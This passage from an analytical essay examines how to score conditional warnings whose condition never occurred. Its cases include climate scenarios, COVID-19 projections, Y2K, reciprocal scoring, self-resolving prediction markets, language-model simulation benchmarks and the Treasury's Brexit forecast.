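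Rescaling also cannot show why a condition failed to occur. In 2026 climate scientists dropped RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions, from the set they were preparing for the next international assessment, and President Trump announced that the UN's projections had been wrong. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, reply that RCP8.5 was always near the top of the range for a world without climate policy, though many people had wrongly presented it as the most likely outcome. That range averaged about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and a middle scenario based on current policies now gives about 2.8°C. They credit policy and technology with the difference of roughly 0.7°C, and warn against crediting them with the full 1.7°C that separates the new scenario from RCP8.5. They also say the true baseline cannot be known.

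### Matching the weeks that came close

Rescaling would not work for an epidemic, because a small change in how fast a virus spreads can multiply the number of cases within weeks. Epidemiologists can instead score their projections only for periods when actual conditions resembled their assumptions.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group of modelling teams formed in December 2020, tested its own projections this way. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it released 14 public rounds of projections for cases, hospital admissions and deaths, reaching three to twelve months ahead. Almost every round had four scenarios, which combined two settings for each of two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less contagious variant. The organisers combined the teams' projections into one forecast, called an ensemble.

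Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, selected 31% of scenario-weeks to score, where a scenario-week is one scenario in one projected week. They first dropped every week after an unanticipated variant became dominant in the US, which happened in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions about vaccines and variants were closest to what happened, or two scenarios if they couldn't choose between them.

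In those weeks, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 79% of the outcomes for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. About one outcome in five therefore fell outside the intervals, when only one in twenty should have. The individual teams were far more overconfident, and their intervals typically contained only about 40% of outcomes.

A forecaster can score well on coverage just by giving very wide intervals, so Howerton and colleagues also used a score that penalises width. For a single 95% interval, the penalty is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If a team projects 10,000 to 30,000 hospital admissions and 31,000 people are admitted, the penalty is 20,000 + 40 × 1,000 = 60,000. For an interval of 5,000 to 35,000, the penalty would have been 30,000. On a weighted average of such penalties, the ensemble beat a simple forecast of no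 change by 46% for cases, 39% for admissions and 58% for deaths.

Matching assumes that the weeks kept were like the scenario in every way that mattered, which is doubtful for several reasons. Some early rounds had scenarios about masks, distancing and other restrictions, but Howerton and colleagues found no good data on how far people complied, so they treated all the settings as equally realistic. They also kept the closest scenario even if it wasn't close. For example, both vaccination settings in the seventh round turned out too low, but the analysis still included one of them.

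Howerton and colleagues checked whether the selection worked. If the models were sound and the matching was good, the scenario-weeks they kept should have had the best scores. That was true in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, scenarios with less realistic assumptions, or weeks after an unexpected variant, scored at least as well, and the researchers say that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

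The Delta and first Omicron waves show that a good match between a scenario's assumptions and what happened does not guarantee an accurate projection. The rounds before the Delta wave used roughly the right contagiousness for Delta but missed the timing and size of the wave, and their scores were the worst of any period. The match did not cover vaccine protection, which had faded unexpectedly fast, or people's behaviour, which had changed during a quiet early summer. The rounds for the first Omicron wave also used realistic assumptions, and they did very well.

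Matching also does little for a warner whose condition never came close to occurring, because it discards her scenario. Health officials used the Hub's projections partly to compare a future with a vaccine campaign to one without it. As with the 2020 election forecasts, scoring the future that happened can't test the projected difference between the two, and Howerton and colleagues say they did not try to test such differences.

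### Rerunning Report 9

Howerton and colleagues suggest that it might be better to rerun the old models with corrected assumptions. The blogger Steve McIntyre raised the same idea in the dispute over Hansen. In Climate Audit's *Hansen Update* (2008), he wanted to judge the quality of the model separately from skill at forecasting emissions. He thought scenario B was a reasonable test only because NASA had not rerun the 1988 model with the actual forcing.

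Other scientists did rerun the model behind one of the best-known warnings of the pandemic. *Report 9*, published by Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government imposed no controls and people did not voluntarily change their behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called that condition unlikely. Britain went into lockdown a week later, so the condition was not met and the warning is void.

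Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran the Imperial code with the data available in March 2020. Their October 2020 *BMJ* paper, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, found that the code would have produced a good forecast of what followed if it had started with a reproduction number of about 3.5. The reproduction number is how many people each case infects, on average, when nobody is immune. *Report 9* had used 2.4 as its main value and tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

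This supports the model, but less strongly than it may seem to. Using a rerun as a test assumes that the new inputs are correct and that nobody chose them to fit the outcome. Here the main reason to favour 3.5 was that it fitted the deaths. A model with one adjustable number can often fit a single curve that rises and falls, so the fit would be more convincing if the 3.5 had come from other evidence. Anyone using the report's own range in March would have expected a slower epidemic than the one that occurred.

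Another rerun was less favorable to the model. In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (2021), Wouter Edeling and colleagues varied inputs to the same program, which has 940, and found that 19 of them accounted for most of the variation in its output. The model could amplify uncertainty in those 19 by up to 300%, and it still fitted the observed deaths poorly. The result of a rerun therefore depends a good deal on who chooses the inputs.

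Correcting the reproduction number does not make the original warning milder. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz),

where R is the reproduction number. With R at 2.4, z is about 88%, and with R at 3.5 it is about 97%. The Imperial model was more detailed and gave 81%, but a higher R would have pushed its death toll up too.

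The estimate of 510,000 deaths is roughly the population of Great Britain (65 million) times the share infected (81%) times the share of infected people who die (just under 1%). Researchers could measure the death rate among infected people without an uncontrolled epidemic. REACT-2, a large antibody survey in England in the summer of 2020, put it at about 0.9%, close to what the report had assumed. Nobody could observe the share who would be infected, because that depends on people carrying on as normal while hospitals fill up.

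### What Sweden showed

Critics of the report chose Sweden as a test because it had come closer than Britain to meeting the report's condition. In the spring of 2020, Sweden kept its primary schools, restaurants and most shops open. Scaled to Sweden's population of about 10 million, the report's figure of 510,000 British deaths would be about 80,000. Sweden had roughly 10,000 Covid-19 deaths by the end of the year.

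That comparison doesn't test the warning, because Sweden didn't meet the condition either. The government banned gatherings of more than 50 people, moved older pupils and students to online teaching, and asked people to work from home if they could. Many Swedes also stayed away from others without being told to, and *Report 9* had excluded such spontaneous changes.

The critics' argument is stronger against the report's milder scenarios. One scenario combined isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 apart from others. *Report 9* projected that these measures would halve deaths to about 250,000 in Great Britain, equivalent to about 40,000 in a population the size of Sweden's. Sweden's policy was at least that strict, yet the country had about a quarter as many deaths by the end of 2020.

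In April 2020 Jasmine Gardner and colleagues, mostly at Uppsala University, made an even less accurate projection, using a model of Sweden similar to Imperial's. They projected about 96,000 deaths, with a range of 52,000 to 183,000, under the policy Sweden was actually following. Because that condition was met, the projection can be scored, and it was far too high. Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths by the end of June.

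This is evidence against the way both models calculated people's behavior from what the authorities told them to do, because frightened people do more than they are told. It bears less on the 510,000 figure, which explicitly assumed that people would not react. But people in Britain were always going to react, so a critic can fairly say that the figure was a poor guide to deaths under a lighter policy, even if it was correct under that assumption.

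The report's strictest scenarios erred in the other direction. With schools closed and the whole population keeping its distance whenever intensive care began to fill, the report projected at most tens of thousands of deaths over two years. The United Kingdom passed 100,000 deaths in January 2021. British restrictions came later and loosened more than those scenarios assumed, so the comparison isn't a clean test either. But a critic could make the same model appear to overestimate deaths by citing only Sweden, or to underestimate them by citing only Britain.

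Sweden's neighbours Norway and Finland acted early and more strictly, and in 2020 they had about a tenth as many Covid-19 deaths per person as Sweden. Contact between people clearly mattered a great deal, as assumed in the Imperial model. But the comparison doesn't show how many people would have died if nobody had reduced their contacts, because no rich country tried that.

### Comparing the unprepared in 2000

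When a warning comes with no model to rescale or rerun, comparison is often the only way to test it. The year 2000 computer problem is the standard case. Many programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900, and experts warned that banking, power and transport could fail if organisations did not find and fix the faults. By common estimates, organisations worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and very little went wrong. The work may have prevented serious failures, an example of the preparedness paradox, or the warning may have been a false alarm.

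If the Y2K warning was right, those who did little to prepare should have suffered. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), argued that they had not. Critics often name Italy, Russia and South Korea as countries that spent little and had no more trouble than the United States or Britain. Within the United States, about 1.5 million small businesses were thought to have done nothing. On 3 January 2000, the first working day of the year, the federal agency that helps small businesses received about 40 calls about computer problems, none of them critical. Many American schools were also far from ready the previous autumn, but they opened normally.

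Quiggin's other evidence is that few people noticed any failures before 1 January 2000, although forecasters had expected about a quarter of all failures to happen by then. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year in 1999, and plenty of programs had been calculating with later dates for years. This is a good test because it checks the warning's own early predictions against what happened, although the programs that calculated furthest ahead were also the ones programmers had most reason to fix first.

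Some faults that people missed did cause harm, however. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months, so more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Two had abortions as a result, and four women who had been told that their risk was low gave birth to babies with the condition. In the United States, a fault cut off information from some spy satellites for several days. These cases show that unfixed programs could fail in serious ways, but they do not show that many failures together would have brought down an economy.

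The larger problem is that a comparison of this kind assumes one organisation's preparations have no effect on another's results. In 1999 the unprepared benefited greatly from the work of others. Software companies fixed their products and sent the corrected versions to customers everywhere, including those who had never thought about the problem. Countries that started late could use tools and lists of faults that others had already paid for.

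Suppose a typical firm's systems contain 100 dangerous faults, 90 of them in software from large suppliers, who fix those 90 for everyone. A careful firm finds and fixes the other ten and has no failures, while a careless firm fixes none of them and has ten. A critic comparing the two would put the danger at ten failures per firm, but each firm would have had 100 if nobody, including the suppliers, had prepared.

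The comparison is also biased by selection. Organisations that depended heavily on old computers had the most reason to prepare, as did the owners of weak dams, and those that prepared least often had the least to lose. Russian power stations, for example, relied less on computers than American ones. No large bank ignored the problem, so there is no unprepared large bank to compare with the others.

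The evidence still supports a limited conclusion. Small firms and schools that only used their suppliers' fixes came to little harm, so advising every organisation to check everything before the deadline probably led to too much spending. Many could have waited and repaired what broke. The predictions of general collapse also look exaggerated, but the evidence for that is weaker because they were about what would happen if suppliers and banks did nothing too.

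### Harm that arrives all at once

The climate projections could be rescaled because slightly more forcing produces slightly more warming. The Hub had hundreds of projected weeks to choose from, and critics of the year 2000 warnings could look at millions of organisations. A warning of a single great catastrophe may involve neither a gradual effect that allows rescaling nor many cases to examine.

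Scaling up from milder conditions can mislead when the mechanism has a threshold, as the dam shows. The foundation might hold when the water is two metres below the top but give way when it is one metre below. If the reservoir stays three metres below the top, there is no damage to scale up, and an engineer who assumed that damage was proportional to water level would wrongly predict none at one metre.

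Smaller events can sometimes be used to test part of a warning. Nuclear winter is the warning that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would rise above the weather, block sunlight and ruin harvests. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated the soot in it, and stayed there for months, much as the warning assumes. But forest fires can't show how much soot a burning city would send that high. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a regional nuclear war in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed below about 12 kilometres and caused no nuclear winter. Earlier simulations had put much more soot higher up and found severe cooling. No past war has included enough nuclear explosions to settle the question, so only simulations are left to test it.

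Without a graded mechanism or comparable cases, we learn very little from the absence of harm. Suppose the dam's inspector thinks it 95% likely that the dam will survive a spring at the lower level, and her critic thinks it 99% likely. If it survives, the odds shift towards the critic by a factor of 99/95, or about 1.04. The same spring would be much more informative if the inspector said beforehand how a weak dam should behave at that level. If she gives a certain rate of seepage an 80% probability and the critic gives it 10%, finding it would shift the odds towards her by a factor of 8, while not finding it would shift them towards the critic by a factor of 4.5.

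## Can a warning be scored when no outcome will ever be seen?

A warning can still be scored if the scorekeeper substitutes something else for the outcome. Once the owner has repaired his dam, nobody will see what it would have done unrepaired. But a scorekeeper can still compare the inspector's 80% with other engineers' forecasts, the last price in a market, or the result of a simulation in which the dam was never repaired. Any of these gives a forecaster a reason to work hard. However, each can be wrong, and a forecaster who makes the same mistake will then get full marks.

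### Predicting the other team

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with strong records and splitting them into two teams that have no contact with each other. The organisers pay each forecaster more the smaller the squared distance between her forecast and the median of the other team's forecasts. They don't need an outcome, so they can score everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

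They can also ask directly about causes, which conditional markets can't do. To learn how a mask mandate would affect Covid-19 deaths, for example, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to suppose that the government imposes one immediately and nothing else changes. With the same wording for a warning, forecasters would estimate the causal probability, P(C|do X).

It isn't obvious why anyone should answer honestly. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search turns up 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Agreeing on any of these figures is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will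 reach the same figure. Then only 500 million can win, and if the prize is large enough they will do the modelling too.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster who reports f loses α(f − θ)² because she cares about matching the truth, θ, and π(f − f̄)² because the prize rewards matching the other forecasters' average, f̄. Her best report is an average of her estimates of θ and f̄, weighted by α and π. If everyone's information is unbiased, she expects the others' average to equal her own estimate of θ, so she reports what she believes.

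That changes if she thinks the others are biased. Suppose she puts the probability at 20%, expects the others to average 60%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best report is (20 + 3 × 60) / 4 = 50%, and a bigger prize would move her report further from her own view.

Karger and colleagues would prevent this by choosing forecasters so accurate that nobody has grounds to expect a bias. They also consider a forecaster who ignores a useful article because they think the other team probably hasn't seen it. If each of 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Keeping the teams anonymous makes it harder for friends to collude, and outside judges can discourage laziness by rewarding careful reasoning.

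### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions that had answers. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Seventeen superforecasters, people who had scored in the top 2% in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, answered the same questions. The researchers randomly offered each online participant a prize for matching the outcomes, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a prize awarded by lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

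| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error of full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the panel did about as well as people who tried to match reality, though slightly worse on the full range. Both groups beat the lottery group. So a good panel can replace the outcome as an incentive. But this panel was good at questions about the next few weeks, and the experiment can't show that a panel would be good at questions nobody can check.

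The second experiment used such questions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated US Covid-19 deaths under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams worked separately, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 that year.

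Later research supported some of this ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the high rank of stay-at-home orders, although the experiment's version was stricter than most real orders.

The forecasters had also predicted total deaths without any new policy, which could be roughly checked against actual deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two careful teams can therefore agree closely on policies while underestimating the deaths. Their policy estimates could still be right, since a forecaster can misjudge an epidemic and still know which measures work best.

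In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Using it for existential risk

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest two uses for the method. In "shadowing", forecasters answer a question that won't resolve for decades and also predict the other team's answer, which gives them some feedback within days. In a "risk-mitigation tournament", they estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without a policy that takes effect immediately. Officials can then compare policies by dividing the difference by each policy's cost. Someone warning about X could enter by giving the chance of C if X happens now and the chance if it doesn't.

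Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", and that the problem is worse for risk mitigation because those forecasts can never be checked. They therefore call reciprocal scores a "silver standard", and would trust the scores only if using them reduced noise or bias in the forecasts, or helped to predict observable events.

### Two camps that understand each other

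In the model above, if everyone's information is wrong by the same amount, every report shifts by that amount, and so does the average. The gap f − f̄ stays the same, so the shared error doesn't change anyone's prize.

The score also can't settle an open disagreement. Suppose 12 engineers think a catastrophe would probably not follow from X but is a serious possibility, at 40%. Another 12 put it at 2%. They have argued for years and know each other's views well. The organisers ask everyone for their own probability and for the other camp's median:

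| | Own probability | Prediction of the other camp's median | Squared error of that prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried camp | 40% | 3% | 0.0001 |
| Calm camp | 2% | 38% | 0.0004 |

Both scores are almost perfect, although the two camps disagree by a factor of 20 about the danger. If X occurred and the catastrophe followed, the Brier losses on their own forecasts would be 0.36 for the worried camp and 0.96 for the calm one. If X occurred and the catastrophe did not follow, the losses would be 0.16 and 0.0004. Neither pair of losses is available because X never occurs.

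Mixing the camps doesn't help. With six worried and six calm engineers on each team, the median belief is halfway between 2% and 40%, or 21%. If everyone expects the other team to report 21%, they can all report it and get perfect scores for a probability that none of them believes. The median is also fragile. If one worried engineer changed her mind, her team's median would fall to 2%.

Defenders can reply that a panel with a strong record is less likely to share a large error, and that its forecasts are better than claims for which nobody is accountable. The first experiment supports them for ordinary questions. Their case is harder to make for catastrophes, because the tournaments that identified superforecasters mostly used questions with a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, acknowledged that nobody had tested whether the same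 selection and training would produce teams that could cope with extreme risks, and saw statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. But they pointed out that people who refuse to estimate such risks still have to decide which ones to prepare for, and so rely on unstated probabilities.

That is a good reason to ask the panel, but not to count a high reciprocal score as evidence that a warning was right.

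### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last trader's report in place of the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports, adds what she knows and states a new probability. The market has a fixed chance of closing after each report, so nobody knows who will be last. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 reports on average.

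The last few traders get a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast towards the final report. If a trader changes the probability from q₀ to q and the final report is r, she earns

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

For example, a market gives a 60% probability to the warning that reopening the old mine would make the ground subside, and a trader raises it to 80%. If the last trader's probability, r, is 90%, she earns 0.9 × 0.288 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.19. If r is 60%, she loses 0.10. An ordinary market with a logarithmic score uses the same formula, but r is 1 if the ground subsides and 0 if it doesn't.

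The flat fee addresses the risk that a trader just before the end will mislead the last one, who treats her report as evidence. If enough traders with their own information come between them, her lie has little effect on the final report and she does better by being honest.

The method assumes that traders are fully rational, start from the same prior probabilities, and have information that is independent given the truth. The last assumption means that if you already knew whether the ground would subside, learning what one trader had seen would tell you nothing about what another had seen. Under these assumptions, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if enough traders at the end get the flat fee. A trader who believes the others are honest then expects to lose by lying. If everyone just repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything from the formula,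 so it doesn't reward the lazy agreement that Anna, Bob and Charlie could have reached.

The theorem guarantees honesty, but the final report is only as good as the traders' information. Suppose the market starts at 50% and five geologists arrive in turn, each with evidence that doubles the odds of subsidence. The odds rise to 32 to 1, or 97%. But if all five unknowingly relied on the same survey, the odds should have doubled only once, to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the market closes at 97%, every trader not on the flat fee still makes a profit. Someone who spotted the mistake and moved the forecast back towards 67% would lose money unless later traders agreed with her.

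Srinivasan and colleagues fairly defend the mechanism by noting that ordinary prediction markets need the same kind of independence to guarantee honesty. But if the mine reopened and the lone dissenter proved right, an ordinary market would eventually pay her, while a self-resolving market never would. Srinivasan and colleagues also report that experiments with related methods have been few and have had mixed results.

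### Worlds that can run again

In a simulation, researchers can make an unmet condition true. They could copy a simulated valley just before the owner repairs the dam, leave out the repair and run the spring 100 times with different weather. If the dam failed in 78 runs, the inspector's 80% would be nearly right. Even if a real dam went unrepaired, researchers would see only whether it failed that one spring.

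IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, used simulations for this reason in its FOCUS programme (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Analysts often draw lessons from claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. According to the programme's announcement, there had been little research on how accurate such claims are.

Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. One of the test worlds was the computer game *Civilization V*, in which empires compete for hundreds of turns. The computer played against itself, and forecasters received a report on one game. One such report was 57 pages long. They then had to say, for example, how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers knew the answer because they had rerun the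 game many times with that change. Teams could also run 50 games of their own. Before reading the report, one forecaster, Ezra Karger, used these games to work out how often each result usually occurred.

Thirty superforecasters answered 100 questions across four simulations. As a team, they were 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than a control group of intelligence-studies students. A team of screened volunteers trained by the contractor Raytheon BBN was 0.37 standard deviations more accurate than the control group. A simulated pandemic was the hardest of the four to predict. Barbara Mellers, one of the superforecasters' researchers, said that epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise them were "way off" in their own forecasts.

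FOCUS seems to have produced few detailed results. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports on Raytheon BBN's teams of three, who spent 12 hours on 18 questions about a simulated game. Including each member's earlier forecasts in the team's average reduced its error by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about what actually happened in the game increased the error by 0.0019. Both effects are tiny, but they give no reason to think that knowing the facts well makes someone good at "what if" questions.

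### Language models and forked games

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models similar tests in *ForecastBench-Sim*, which uses Freeciv, a free game like *Civilization*. They saved a game at turn 60, changed one thing and let the altered game continue, which gave an outcome for scoring forecasts of P(C|do X). In two pilots, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. All nine models forecast the altered game more accurately, on average, when they knew about the change. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations. They also gave ten people ordinary forecasting questions about the game, and the group's average forecast was no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

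Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven models. They compared each altered game with an unaltered copy, and also made "placebo" changes that should have had little or no effect. Their score for the size of an effect is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 100 gold and a model predicts 250, the score is 1 − 150/100 = −0.5.

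In the main setting, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all eleven scored below zero on size. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. Luck in the games can't explain the negative scores, because a model could have scored zero by predicting no effect. Li and colleagues blame overreaction, since the models changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. If these models issued warnings, they would often get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. With a game manual and other tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from −0.60 to +0.13.

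Being good at ordinary forecasting did not reliably mean being good at predicting effects. GLM-5.3 made the best ordinary forecasts of quantities such as a civilisation's treasury, but it ranked second at predicting the size of effects and eighth at predicting their direction. This weakens the case for choosing a reciprocal-scoring panel by its ordinary track record. Organisers could also test candidates on altered simulations.

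*SocietyBench* (2026) also describes its forecasts as counterfactual, but it uses real events with the names and dates disguised. Disguising them makes it harder for a model to recall the answer, but it doesn't provide an outcome for a condition that never occurred.

When forecasts are scored against a simulation, forecasters can't score well just by agreeing with each other. If they all give the dam a 5% chance of failing and it fails in 78 of 100 runs, they all score badly. But the simulation's designers can make mistakes. If they overlook the water level at which the real foundation gives way, forecasters who also overlook it will score well, and an inspector who knows about it will score badly.

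Models that do well in these games also tend to do well at forecasting real events. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 across 30 models, and Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 in groups of four to six. But these correlations provide little evidence of skill with conditions that never occurred, because the real events all happened. Simulations are therefore better for testing the people and models that issue warnings than for testing a particular warning, unless there is separate evidence that the simulation gets the dangerous mechanism right.

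## Why do warners and critics disagree about whether the condition was met?

Warners and critics disagree mostly because they judge whether the condition was met after they know what happened, when each side knows which answer would help it. In a simulated valley, the researchers decide whether the owner repairs the dam, so nobody can argue about it. In real life, the warner and her critics must work out whether the condition occurred, often from an incomplete description.

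The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how the outcome affects this judgement in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). Experts on the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada had made five-year forecasts for those countries, assuming that the underlying forces stayed the same. Afterwards, Tetlock asked how far they agreed that this ceteris paribus clause had failed, and how confident they were in their own understanding. These are their average ratings, with agreement on a nine-point scale:

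| | Experts who had been wrong | Experts who had been right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the clause had failed | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| Confidence in their own understanding | 6.5 | 6.8 |

Some difference in the first row is reasonable. Suppose an expert thinks her theory is 70% likely to be right and, separately, that there is a 20% chance of something upsetting the background conditions. If the theory is right and the background is stable, her forecast has a 90% chance of coming true. Otherwise it has a 50% chance. Bayes' rule then gives:

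| | Before | After a correct forecast | After a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her theory is right | 70% | 79% | 46% |
| The background changed | 20% | 14% | 36% |

So after a failure she should blame the background more, but she should also become a good deal less confident in her theory. Tetlock's experts did blame the background, but those who had been wrong ended up almost as confident as those who had been right. That is hard to justify unless the experts who were wrong had started out much more confident.

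Tetlock cautioned that such defences can be correct. In 1995, for example, Quebec voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point, so an expert who had forecast the break-up of Canada could fairly say she was nearly right. An expert who had forecast that Canada would stay together had just as much reason to say he was nearly wrong, but people seldom volunteer that.

### Excuses with evidence of their own

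Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how to tell a sound excuse from an empty one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* presents this as a dilemma. "When supply rises, the price falls" is false if it allows no exceptions, because sometimes the price doesn't fall. But "When supply rises, the price falls unless something interferes" may mean only that the price falls unless it doesn't.

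The philosopher Marc Lange gives the example of someone who says she can run a four-minute mile. After each failure she adds an exception, first for the track she ran on and then for sunny Tuesdays in March. Her listeners soon realise that she hasn't committed herself to anything.

In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a test for ceteris paribus clauses, which they compared to cheques. Whoever uses such a clause promises that an interfering factor explains each failure, that there is evidence for this explanation apart from the failure, and that the factor also explains something else. If the promise can't be kept, the clause was worthless from the start.

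Suppose the unrepaired dam still stands, and the inspector says this is because the owner kept the reservoir low. Her excuse passes because gauge readings would confirm it, and the low water would also explain why the fields downstream went dry. The excuse would fail if she said the foundation must have had some hidden strength and her only evidence was that the dam is still there.

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, showed that the test accepts absurd laws, such as the law that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and that structure also explains how the ball responds to heat. Every exception has an independent explanation of this kind, so the law passes, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. By the same reasoning,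 a crank could warn that dams painted green collapse, and then explain each surviving green dam by its sound foundation.

The test is therefore useful for rejecting excuses, but an excuse that passes is not evidence that the warning was right. To show that, the warner needs cases in which nothing interfered and the harm followed more often than it otherwise would have.

### The recession after the Brexit vote

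On 23 May 2016, a month before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, HM Treasury (2016) published an analysis of what would happen in the two years after a vote to leave. In the milder of its two scenarios, the economy would shrink for four quarters in a row. After two years, output would be 3.6% lower than if the country had voted to remain, and unemployment would be about 520,000 higher. In the "severe shock" scenario the figures were 6% and 820,000. George Osborne, the finance minister, wrote in the foreword that the shock would push the economy into recession.

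Britain voted to leave, and there was no recession in those two years. The economist Patrick Minford, who supported leaving, cited growth of 0.5% in the third quarter of 2016 and called this a total contradiction of the Treasury's forecasts. By February 2017, Full Fact's *Brexit and economic apocalypse* (2017) had also concluded that the immediate damage had not happened, apart from a large fall in the pound.

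The Treasury's defenders can answer that its analysis assumed things that did not happen. Civil Service World's *Key assumptions in Treasury’s Brexit warnings proved untrue, say auditors* reports several of these assumptions from a review by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending.

| | Assumed in May 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice of leaving, under Article 50 of the EU treaty | Straight after the vote | March 2017 |
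| Bank of England interest rate | No change | Cut from 0.5% to 0.25% |
| Bank of England bond buying | No change | £60 billion more government bonds |

Independent evidence supports both excuses, since anyone can look up the Bank's decisions and the date of the Article 50 notice. The Treasury had also written in advance that its scenarios held monetary policy fixed, and that the Prime Minister had said people would expect the Article 50 process to start straight away.

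The delay is still a weak excuse. The Treasury had expected the referendum result, not the notice, to raise uncertainty, and had expected financial markets to react to the result immediately. It had also warned that a longer process would mean more uncertainty, so a late start could have made things worse. When the government gave notice in March 2017, no recession followed in the remaining 15 months of the forecast.

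The Bank's response better explains why there was no recession than why the forecast was so far off. Andrew Lilico, an economist who criticised the analysis when it came out, pointed out that the forecast recession consisted of four quarterly falls of 0.1% each. A small stimulus could have turned those into small rises. But the economy grew by 0.5% in the third quarter, 0.6 percentage points above the forecast, and the Bank didn't act until August, a month into that quarter.

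Whether a reaction to the vote can count as a failure of "other things being equal" also depends on the kind of ceteris paribus clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds. A comparative clause requires other factors to stay the same, except those the condition itself influences. An exclusive clause requires all disturbing factors to be absent, whatever their source. The Bank cut its rate because of the vote, and the notice came late partly because the Prime Minister, David Cameron, resigned the morning after he lost. Both changes were among the vote's effects, so neither is an excuse under a comparative clause, though both could be under an exclusive one.

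The comparative reading seems fairer for a warning addressed to voters. They could choose whether to leave but not what the Bank would do next, so they needed to know what would happen once everyone had reacted. On that reading, the condition was met but the predicted recession did not occur. It remains untested whether a recession would have followed if notice had been immediate and the Bank had not acted.

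The Treasury did state that it assumed fixed policy, but it mainly discussed how a change in policy could make the damage worse, listing a sharp tightening among the factors it had left out. A reader would hardly have guessed that a loosening of policy might later be given as the reason the recession never came. According to Civil Service World, the Treasury also said that it was not producing a forecast. That defence is hard to reconcile with its own conclusion that a recession "would be expected to follow even in the more cautious scenario".

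Anyone who says the late notice and the rate cut void the Treasury's warning has to disregard its successes as well, including its correct prediction that the pound would fall heavily.

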